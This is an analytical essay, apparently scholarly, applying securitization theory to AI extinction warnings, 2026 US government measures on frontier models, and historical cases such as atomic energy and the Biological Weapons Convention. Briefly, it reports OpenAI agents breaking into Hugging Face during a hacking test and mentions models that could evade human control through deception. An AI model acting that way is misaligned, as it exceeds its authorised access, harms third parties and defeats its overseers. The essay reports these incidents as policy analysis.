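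"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. The main finding about government is that the logic, risk-based or threat-based, varied with the institution. The authors' clearest contrast is between President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% and 10.67%. The report also mentioned China 696 times. The authors therefore class the order as mainly risk-based and the report as threat-based.

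They suggest that the party in power may also matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, and one of Trump's orders, from 2020, leaned towards risk. Two of the twenty-five texts, including a State Department text from September 2024, contained no securitizing language.

Most of the technical texts had humanity as the referent object, so the authors class them as macrosecuritization. Aschenbrenner's essay was an exception because he wants to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China, which makes it a case of national securitization.

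Within the macrosecuritization group, the authors distinguish the International Dialogues from the Center for AI Safety. The scientists at the Dialogues warned in 2024 of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", but they wanted technical research and "a prudent international governance regime". The authors call this risk-based because it conveys urgency without calling for extraordinary measures. They class the Center's 2023 extinction statement as threat-based because, in their reading, it presents AI as an existential threat, calls for urgent action, goes beyond conventional risk management and lists AI alongside nuclear war, which governments have historically met with exceptional measures.

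### Problems with the coding

Most of that is hard to find in the sentence itself. The word "risk" appears twice and "threat" never does, and "mitigating" is a term from risk management. The sentence mentions no adversary or deadline, and it proposes no measures, let alone unconventional ones. The comparison with nuclear war is the best evidence for securitization, but governments have responded to that danger with arms control treaties as well as missiles on alert, and Hendrycks cited the cooperation. The sentence also compares AI with pandemics, which countries mostly handle through public health agencies.

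The authors also seem to have used a different test for each text. Their framework treats existential danger as a mark of threat, and the scientists at the Dialogues explicitly named such a danger. Both texts are threat-based if the stakes decide the classification, but if the measures decide it, the Dialogues are risk-based and the 2023 statement fits neither class. This matters for their argument because they go on to recommend managing AI as a risk and, in time, through ordinary politics. On a plainer reading, the 2023 signatories asked for nothing that conflicts with that advice.

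Odder still, they count an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as portraying humanity as the threatened referent object, even though its author rejects the idea of AI as an existential risk and wants regulations to address "the real risks of these applications and not fictional ones". Their reason is that the article still acknowledges global risks. If denying the existential threat can count towards macrosecuritization, finding macrosecuritization in most of the technical debate means rather little.

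The government results are more reliable, and the published counts allow a rough check. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, which is about 6% of the uses of "risk", compared with about 2% for "threat" and under 1% for "adversary". So regulation tends to be discussed along with risks and seldom along with enemies. "Militarization" overlaps with about 7% of the uses of "adversary", but with only 2% to 3% of the uses of either "risk" or "threat". Whether a passage mentions a rival is therefore a much better guide to how military it is than whether it says "threat" or "risk", which is a poor one.

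Even so, the percentages partly reflect the type of document. An executive order directs agencies, so it will contain a lot about regulation, and a national security commission will write about defence. The highest reported share of "militarization", 43.7%, is in a background paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, whose job is to inform legislators. An analyst there can describe military uses of AI throughout a paper without asking anyone to accept that there is an emergency.

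The choice of texts also limits the results. The authors looked for government documents that already linked AI to security, risk or threats, so they cannot show how much of American AI policy uses such language. The sample of the press is unclear. The reference list contains nothing from CNN or The New York Times, and the pieces cited as news come from the *Bulletin* and from the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects experts' comments for journalists. The authors also say the Center for AI Safety published statements during the International Dialogues, but the earliest Dialogues statement they cite came five months after the extinction statement.

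Readers also can't easily check the coding. The article has no figure for agreement between coders, the usual test of whether a second person would label the same passages the same way. It also lacks a full list of the texts or of the thirty codes. Ulloa Ruiz led the processing of the texts, and both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research. The Observatory has an interest in policies for managing catastrophic risks, and the article ends by recommending them. That interest does not explain the doubtful reading of the 2023 statement, since "threat-based" is the less flattering label in the article's scheme.

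The texts are all meant to be American, so the findings may not apply to China or the European Union, where different institutions write about AI. But some of the texts are only loosely American, since the Dialogues were held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and professors from Chinese universities signed the extinction statement.

Better coding would still leave out the audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that securitization means a persuasive portrayal of danger, but the frequency of a word is little evidence of whether anyone was persuaded. For Iraq, polls and recorded votes provided such evidence. The closest equivalent in this sample is Biden's order, which was an act of government as well as a text. It required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that makers of drugs and aircraft already face similar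 rules.

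## Have the warnings taken AI out of ordinary politics?

The warnings have persuaded many people that AI could endanger humanity, but no government has taken emergency measures to prevent human extinction. The United States government used unusual powers over AI companies in 2026, though officials cited national security and hacking, not extinction. Scholars use several tests for successful securitization, so whether any of this counts depends on the test.

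### Competing tests of success

The 1998 book that set out the theory contains at least three tests of whether an issue has been securitized, which Floyd (2016) compares in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*. Under the first, the audience decides. Under the second, nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, so long as the claim makes breaking the rules legitimate. The third includes emergency action and "breaking free of rules" among the components of securitization. If a public is frightened but its government does nothing unusual, the issue has been securitized by the first test but not by the third.

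Floyd thinks the theory's founders meant that an issue is securitized once the relevant audience accepts it as a threat, and that the securitization succeeds only when extraordinary measures follow. Mark Salter, who has studied counter-terrorism programmes, looks for new executive powers as evidence of securitization. In his view, a government that only continues its existing policies has not securitized anything.

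Floyd proposes a looser test. It is met when someone identifies a threat, that person or someone under their orders then acts differently, and they justify the change by pointing to the threat. The action can be unremarkable. She drops the requirement that an audience accept the claim, because governments sometimes act against the public's wishes and sometimes fail to act when they have its support. She also drops the requirement that the threat be to survival. People who can only urge others to act make what she calls securitizing requests, a label that would fit the warnings scientists signed in 2023 and 2025.

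Scholars also disagree about what counts as exceptional. In the classic picture, a leader sets the law aside, but liberal democracies rarely do this now. They may instead pass laws or grant emergency powers that people would accept only because of the threat, or use existing emergency laws and security agencies to deal with a new kind of problem. Floyd counts all of these as exceptional. *Symposium introduction*, on her later theory of when securitization is morally permissible, reserves the term for measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence they risk. A president's use of a wartime law to make companies file reports is exceptional by the first standard but falls well short of the second.

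### Has an audience accepted the threat?

Governments gave an early sign of accepting the warnings in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but they took on no binding duties, and the catastrophic harm they mentioned could fall far short of human extinction.

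The most useful recent figures on public opinion are American. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, a claim close to the one in the 2023 extinction statement. But people who see a moderate risk may not think it urgent, or be willing to give anything up to reduce it. Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll did favour a specific measure, delaying superintelligence, but waiting for a product that nobody has yet used is a small sacrifice for most people.

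Votes are firmer evidence than poll answers. By Giella's count, voters in the November 2026 elections passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Gallup had found that 70% of Americans opposed building them in their area. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called the election results "an unmistakable message". The votes are harder to interpret, though, because someone can vote against a data centre over its noise or electricity use without believing that AI will kill anybody. Ballot measures are also a very ordinary form of politics.

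Paul Roe's distinction between moral and formal support, which helped to explain the British decision on Iraq, also applies here. American voters have given the warnings some moral support, but formal support would have to come from Congress or the president, and neither has given it. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Sanders described the recent outages in banking, air travel and email as a possible start of "catastrophic breakdowns", while President Trump said he was not worried about them.

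Judged by whether their audience accepts them, the warnings have partly succeeded in the United States. Much of the public accepts that the danger exists, but the institutions whose consent would have legal force do not treat it as an emergency. There is much less evidence about the public in other countries, which matters because the claim is made in the name of all humanity.

### What politicians have proposed

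On 2 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and called for "immediate and bold action from Congress". He warned that people might lose control of AI, which could then "threaten the very existence of humanity". His speech therefore both described a threat to survival and made the demand for drastic measures that the 2023 statement lacked. It led to no vote or change in the law.

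Sanders put the measures he wanted into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Gioino reports that it had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

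This is an unusual way to handle an emergency, because Sanders was asking the legislature to act, and his colleagues can amend, delay or reject his proposal. He compared AI with an unsafe toy and with a restaurant that makes its customers sick, both of which governments deal with under everyday safety law. Roe has pointed out that legislatures can also act exceptionally, for instance by rushing a bill through, but Sanders's bill has sat in committee for nearly three months. The measures in the bill are far more unusual than the way he is trying to pass it.

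Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an immediate national moratorium on AI data centres, to last until strong safeguards were in place. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, says that slowing AI down would "give democracy a chance to catch up". Wæver feared that talk of emergency would shut down debate. The sponsors in effect reply that AI is already moving faster than the debate, so a halt would give people more time for it. This position is at least coherent, although the bill would also temporarily settle by law one of the main questions being debated.

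International proposals have been milder. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is very short by diplomatic standards, but Guterres was asking for negotiation, and he has no power to make any state take part.

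The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from earlier the same month, has been signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It breaks no existing rules and creates hardly any new ones. If governments had really come to fear extinction, one would expect them to have agreed to more.

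### Which measures have governments taken?

Biden's executive order of October 2023 rested partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Biden used the Act's power to gather information. AI companies had to report on their training runs, their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The safety-test reports were starting in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

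This order has the clearest connection with the warnings of all the measures that took effect. The models it covered included ones that could evade human control through deception. It also meets Floyd's lower bar, since Biden applied an old defence law to a new kind of problem. But Congress had granted the power decades earlier, and the companies only had to provide information. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He would surely have found the reports harder to drop if the public and Congress had seen them as a matter of survival.

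The use of a wartime law also doesn't prove that anyone has declared a real emergency. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* lists ventilators, fire hoses and baby formula among the products for which they have used it. If every use of the Act counted as securitization, Biden's use of it for baby formula would count too.

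American officials threatened a much stronger use of the Act in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to agree to unrestricted military use of its technology. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes a meeting at which officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Act so they could use its software anyway. According to Lawfare, they probably meant the Act's core power to compel companies, and the threat was "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting rule.

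Anthropic refused. Trump then directed all federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). A government may choose its suppliers, so the directive is less remarkable than the threat that came before it. The Pentagon wanted the company to lift limits it had set on AI, whereas the people who signed the extinction warnings wanted tighter limits.

The most unusual measures came that summer. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Less than two weeks later, the government cited national security and imposed export controls on two Anthropic models,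 Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reports that the company responded by disabling both models for all its customers. Governments normally use export controls to keep goods from foreign buyers, but in this case American customers lost access too.

The administration also began to influence who could use new models. OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model after the administration asked it to. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and organisations would get access to the latest models, which developers had previously decided themselves. In the same report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied this, saying that the administration does not approve private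 companies' releases.

By October, Conner (2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. This is the closest thing in the record to the theory's exceptional measures, because the rules were secret, the June order had disclaimed any power to block a launch, and Congress had not debated a licensing law. Still, officials described little of this in terms of human survival. In July, for example, the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with cybersecurity weaknesses.

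Defence powers came up again in November, in a dispute over who should run Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials believed to be a spy. The board reinstated him after the administration became involved. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Washington Post, says that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act to put pressure on the board. The Act gives the president no say in who runs a private company, but the government could have used it to push Nvidia into less profitable military work. A Pentagon official denied that anyone had proposed this. If the report is right, officials considered using an emergency law to influence a dispute that had nothing to do with AI's danger to humanity.

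California responded to a failure of control in a much more conventional way. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of everything in this record, the incident comes nearest to what the warnings describe, because AI systems did serious harm that their developer had not intended. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI can contest the evidence, and a court will decide.

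The answer is therefore no by the strictest test, which requires emergency measures against a threat to human survival. Salter's test gives a different result, since the American executive gained a say over new models. Floyd's test probably does too, because officials changed what they did and cited national security as the reason, although an unpublished framework makes the connection hard to check. But these officials securitized a danger to the United States rather than to human survival, so those who warned of extinction cannot count it as their success. Critics would need evidence that the warnings brought it about before blaming them for it.

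Judging by the reactions, exceptional measures have not become legitimate either. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act as a tool "to extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) described mounting criticism of the limits on new models. Huang's return caused fury in Congress, where lawmakers were going ahead with hearings (PBS News, *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress*, 2026). The administration often got its way, but without the quiet acceptance that an appeal to security can bring in securitization theory.

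### Has AI become routine security work?

The Paris School looks for securitization in the daily work of security professionals rather than in speeches and declared emergencies. In the past two years, that work has come to include a good deal of AI.

Britain's government set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as cyberattacks, crime and the use of AI to help make chemical or biological weapons. They also said it would work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists and form a joint team on criminal misuse with the Home office, the interior ministry. The government needed no emergency powers or vote in Parliament to make these changes. The institute stayed within the science department and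 tests models much as it did before, so its priorities and partners changed more than its authority.

Changes in the United States went further. Under Biden's order, companies sent their reports to the Commerce Department. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 instead gives national security agencies early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. It also provides for classified tests of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. Officials who run these tests will know more about what the models can do than anyone in the public debate, and they will be able to choose how much to reveal. Bigo and Huysmans would recognise this pattern, in which specialists gain authority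 over a danger by measuring it.

Some of this activity treats AI as something valuable to protect. In the same month as the order, a presidential memo told national security agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard advanced models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on the memo. Soldiers and analysts who use AI at work are not treating it as a threat either. The danger in the memo is that a rival will steal or damage AI, whereas in the extinction warnings AI itself is the danger to humanity.

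A few security officials use language closer to the warnings. Sanders said, according to Common Dreams, that the head of the CIA has likened AI models to "digital nuclear weapons" and to a doomsday device. Such comparisons could one day support emergency measures, but states also want to own nuclear weapons.

The Paris School's approach has its own problem, because it sets no clear limit on what counts as securitization. Michael Williams, another security scholar, asked whether a series of minor changes in regulation should count, or only more spectacular decisions. Wæver similarly asked Huysmans how researchers can recognize security if it no longer takes a distinctive form. If every contact between an AI company and a security agency counts, the answer to whether AI has left ordinary politics will always be yes. A stricter test is whether the power to make a decision has shifted. That has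 barely happened in Britain, but if CNBC's sources are right, it has happened in the United States, where the government now helps decide who may use the most capable new models.

So AI has partly become security work through routine practice, more in the United States than in Britain, and mainly where models can help people break into computer systems. The warnings of extinction were probably not the main reason. Security agencies already dealt with hacking, and they could take on this new form of it without accepting any claim about human extinction. Jobs, data centres and the effects of AI on children are still matters for elections, bills and lawsuits.

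## Why have states seldom acted together on threats to humanity?

In 2026, the American government used unusual powers over AI to protect the nation, while international promises about dangers to everyone stayed vague and voluntary. Nathan Sears thought this kind of pattern was much older than AI. His dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, examines why the great powers have agreed that some dangers threaten humanity and call for extraordinary action, but have not agreed about others. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

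### Sears's explanation

Sears starts from the lack of a world government, which leaves the most powerful states to decide among themselves whether a warning on humanity's behalf leads to action. Sears uses the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a danger to humanity and proposes a solution, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

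He describes two security narratives that compete for the great powers' attention. In humanity securitization, everyone is in danger and the remedy is mutual restraint, which may include limits on sovereignty. In national securitization, one nation is in danger, usually from a rival, and the remedy is to build military strength and stay ahead. The same facts can support either narrative. A government that learns a new weapon could destroy civilisation may conclude that nobody should have the weapon, or that it should get the weapon first.

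Three conditions affect which narrative prevails. The first is how stable the balance of power is among states, since a government has more to fear from a rival's next advance when that balance is shifting. The second is the power and interests of those in each country who try to persuade the government, such as scientists, generals and companies. The third is what political leaders believe about the threats they face. National securitization prevails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

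Sears worried that governments fail to securitize the largest dangers, whereas Wæver usually worried that they securitize too much. Hobson and Corry observe that Sears thought security both attainable and desirable. But he shared part of Wæver's concern, because in his account appeals on behalf of humanity fail when appeals to national security succeed.

Sears considered ten attempts to securitize a danger to humanity. The four that at least partly succeeded concerned nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests). The other six concerned international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. He studied atomic energy, biological weapons and AI in detail.

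### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

On 25 April 1945, more than three months before Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned President Harry Truman in a memo on the atomic bomb that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" (Mian and Pelopidas 2022). Some scientists had worried earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the weapon before anyone used it. Both refused, and they agreed that someone should make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

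The main attempt at international control came after the war. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted by Lewis-Jones). Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines. No state could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The talks had produced no agreement by the end of the year, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

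All three of Sears's conditions favoured national securitization. The war had removed Germany and Japan as great powers and left two victors with an unsettled relationship, one of which held a temporary monopoly on the bomb. The scientists who campaigned for international control had expertise and public sympathy, but the supporters of a national programme outmanoeuvred them. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures on humanity's behalf, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered the idea, according to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's work.

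Because every condition favored the same outcome, it is hard to tell from this case which one mattered. If Stalin would have rejected any plan, the American debate made no difference. Baruch's speech also shows how hard it can be to separate the two narratives. He spoke for humanity, but his plan would have left the United States as the only country with nuclear weapons during the transition, so Soviet diplomats had good reason to see a national interest behind it.

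### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–1972

The second case, biological weapons, went better, at least in that it produced a treaty. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on these weapons, which diplomats had until then discussed together with chemical ones. President Richard Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries, and warned that such weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons.

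Sears's conditions were more favourable this time. The superpowers had reached rough nuclear parity and were trying to improve their relations. Biological weapons had few powerful defenders in Washington, and Nixon described the weapons as a danger to the whole world.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the great powers gave up very little by signing the treaty. Germ weapons were slow and difficult to aim, and both superpowers could deter an attack with nuclear weapons instead. If this is the real reason, the agreement could weaken as the weapons become more useful. The Hoover Institution (2025) warns that differences in DNA may one day let an attacker target one person or group, which would undermine one of Nixon's three reasons for giving the weapons up.

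The convention's success is also doubtful, and Belfield wrote in *Nathan Sears* that he would have pressed Sears on this point. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Zanders (2001), in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, argued that a disarmament treaty should at least remove the weapon from the threats states must take into account. The convention failed by that standard because it had no inspectors who could have caught the Soviet programme.

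Negotiators later tried to add a system for checking compliance, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the recollections of the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, who complained that many committed Western delegations had taken the chemical weapons treaty as their model. The failure is a problem for Sears's theory. The United States had no rival of comparable strength in 2001, so the distribution of power was about as stable as it ever gets, yet the talks still failed, partly over how inspections should work.

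The classification matters because the convention is the only one of Sears's three detailed cases that he counts as a success. If success means agreement between the great powers, he can compare the convention with the failures of 1946 and of AI. If it means a reduction in the danger, as his own definition of failure suggests, all three cases are failures, and he has much less evidence that his conditions make the difference.

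### AI since 2014

Sears dates the AI case from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Sears took the prospect seriously himself, and in *Scientific Progress vs. Power Politics* (2019) he listed superintelligence with gene editing and geoengineering among the technologies that might greatly expand human power over nature.

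Governments have paid more attention to competing with each other than to the threat AI might pose to humanity. China's 2017 plan set targets for its AI industry and, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), marked a considerable step towards becoming a global technology superpower. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that "America's technological predominance" was under threat. Sears concluded that the great powers had not come to see AI as an existential threat to humanity and had instead securitized it as a means to national supremacy. When he died, he was planning a paper on AI and "the tragedy of great power politics", with one scenario about superintelligence and another about a doomsday machine.

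The domestic actors have changed most since then. In 2022 the warnings came mainly from academics and a few well-known outsiders. The heads of the leading AI companies and a senator have since joined them. But those companies are competing to build the technology, and American security agencies now have more influence over it than when Sears was writing.

Leaders have moved less. The Bletchley declaration, which both the United States and China signed, came closest to the great power consensus Sears was looking for, but the two countries have made no binding agreement on AI since. They also remain rivals, so the first of Sears's conditions is no more favourable than before. He would almost certainly still count AI as a failure.

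But a newer argument could change how the two narratives relate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) urges policymakers to recognise that humanity could lose control of AI in an arms race, a risk it calls less familiar than the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because a country that is falling behind may see its rival's project as a threat to its existence and attack before it is finished. On this view, the United States can pursue its national interests by holding back.

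If leaders accepted that argument, they could choose restraint while thinking only of their own country. Sears treats the two narratives as competitors, but they have supported the same policy before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles, each for its own reasons, which Belfield calls an excellent example of great power cooperation. So a national narrative need not prevent cooperation, which fits Lewis-Jones's view that existential security depends on national interest. But it does prevent cooperation when leaders think they can escape the shared danger by winning.

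### Technological lock-in

Sears explains why states fail to agree when a danger is new. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, also examines why states keep a technology after its dangers have become obvious. It develops an argument that Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham, had been making for almost twenty years.

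The first reason is timing. When physicists built the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity and whether it required extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances, military plans and careers around nuclear weapons, which made the weapons difficult and costly to remove. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. A society can easily change course while a technology is new, but by the time it knows enough about the effects, it has come to depend on the technology.

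Governments take a gamble by keeping nuclear weapons. Many people believe that these weapons make major wars less frequent but far more destructive if one happens. The chance of disaster in any one year may be small enough to seem acceptable, but it accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is a constant 1% a year. The chance of at least one war over *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% over a decade, 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries.

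The benefits and harms also fall on different generations. Rendall, in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, wrote that deterrence gives people alive today "a better chance of dying in bed", while every generation after a nuclear war would live with the damage. Each new generation faces the same choice, so each may keep relying on deterrence until a war happens.

Voters do not seem to make this calculation consciously. Surveys during the Cold War and since have found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested that people thought of nuclear war as something in the distant future that they could do nothing about. Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, calls the wider problem the "tragedy of the uncommons",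 which CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* describes as the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophes. Societies cannot learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error, as they can with overfishing a lake.

Rendall argues that states cannot sustain nuclear deterrence indefinitely because the risk of war accumulates. This follows if the yearly chance of war stays above some minimum, but not if it keeps falling fast enough. If the chance began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total chance of war would never exceed about 18%. Anyone who defends long-term deterrence therefore has to explain what would keep pushing the risk down. A long period without a war does not explain this, because good luck would produce one too.

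Whether any of this applies to AI depends on what kind of danger AI is. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, such as nuclear deterrence, which grow the longer people remain in a dangerous condition, from transition risks, which end once a dangerous change is complete. Many writers treat superintelligence as a transition risk, since humanity would be safe once somebody had built a machine that reliably did what people wanted. The 2026 article questions this, because making AI safe may be a long and messy process and a solution may not last. In that case companies and governments could keep accepting small risks, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark who earn five times as much money at each rung. The top rung explodes and kills everyone, but no one knows which rung that is.

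This account leads to different advice from Sears's. If rivalry is the main obstacle, governments should try to improve relations and persuade leaders that they share a danger, and good moments for this may come at any stage. But if the main obstacle is dependence, each year of use makes a later ban harder, so governments have reason to act early even when relations are bad and the evidence is incomplete. For AI, that would mean settling limits while experts still disagree about the danger, when governments are also least willing to accept them.

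### Other explanations and the problem of circularity

Several scholars have explained the same failures without relying on competing security narratives. Florian Rabitz argued in 2025 that uncertainty and unequal capabilities make cooperation on a new technology very difficult at first. Cooperation becomes easier over time, but by then states and industries depend on the technology. Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear powers have come to see the bomb as part of their identity, so disarmament would threaten that identity even if it made them safer. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue from the cases of nuclear weapons and climate change that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as permanent conditions instead of emergencies to resolve.

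These explanations are hard to tell apart with so few cases. The ten attempts Sears studies also overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. How little states had to give up explains several of the successes about as well as rivalry does. The treaty against nuclear proliferation mainly restricted countries that did not yet have the bomb, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If great powers cooperate mostly when they have little to give up, the outlook for AI is worse than Sears's theory suggests, because even friendly governments would hesitate to abandon something so valuable.

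A deeper problem is that Sears's definition of failure includes an inadequate response, so the failure of macrosecuritization cannot explain why states responded inadequately. His three conditions are meant to avoid this circularity, and they can if researchers assess them before looking at the outcome. That is difficult in practice, because a historian who knows that the talks of 1946 collapsed can easily find signs of an unstable balance of power and suspicious leaders. AI offers a fairer test, because Sears made his judgement in 2022. The great powers have still not agreed on binding limits, but many people would have predicted that without any theory.

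The definition can also obscure successes that did not involve securitization. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together through the World Health Organization on a public health campaign to eradicate smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Smallpox did not threaten human extinction, but the example suggests that rivals can sometimes protect everyone by ordinary means, without agreeing that humanity faces an emergency.

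Finally, Sears assumes that the dangers he studies are real. He asks why states did too little about them, and his answer is not evidence that the dangers existed. A government may fail to act on a warning because it is preoccupied with a rival or because it has examined the warning and found it weak, and the inaction looks the same in both cases. There is plenty of separate evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous, including two destroyed cities and decades of tests. Someone who doubts that AI could end human life can accept everything Sears wrote about 1946 and still think that governments have been right not to treat AI as an emergency.

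## What happens when advanced AI is framed as a threat to the nation?

Since 2024, several American writers have argued that superintelligence is a matter of national security. Some of them also believe that it could kill everyone. The writers and their critics disagree about whether a state that tries to protect itself will make everyone else safer or less safe.

### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. The threat he describes is that the Chinese Communist Party will get superintelligence first.

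Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of a billion scientists and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. China was behind in 2024, but he thought it could catch up by stealing American companies' algorithms and building power plants faster than the United States.

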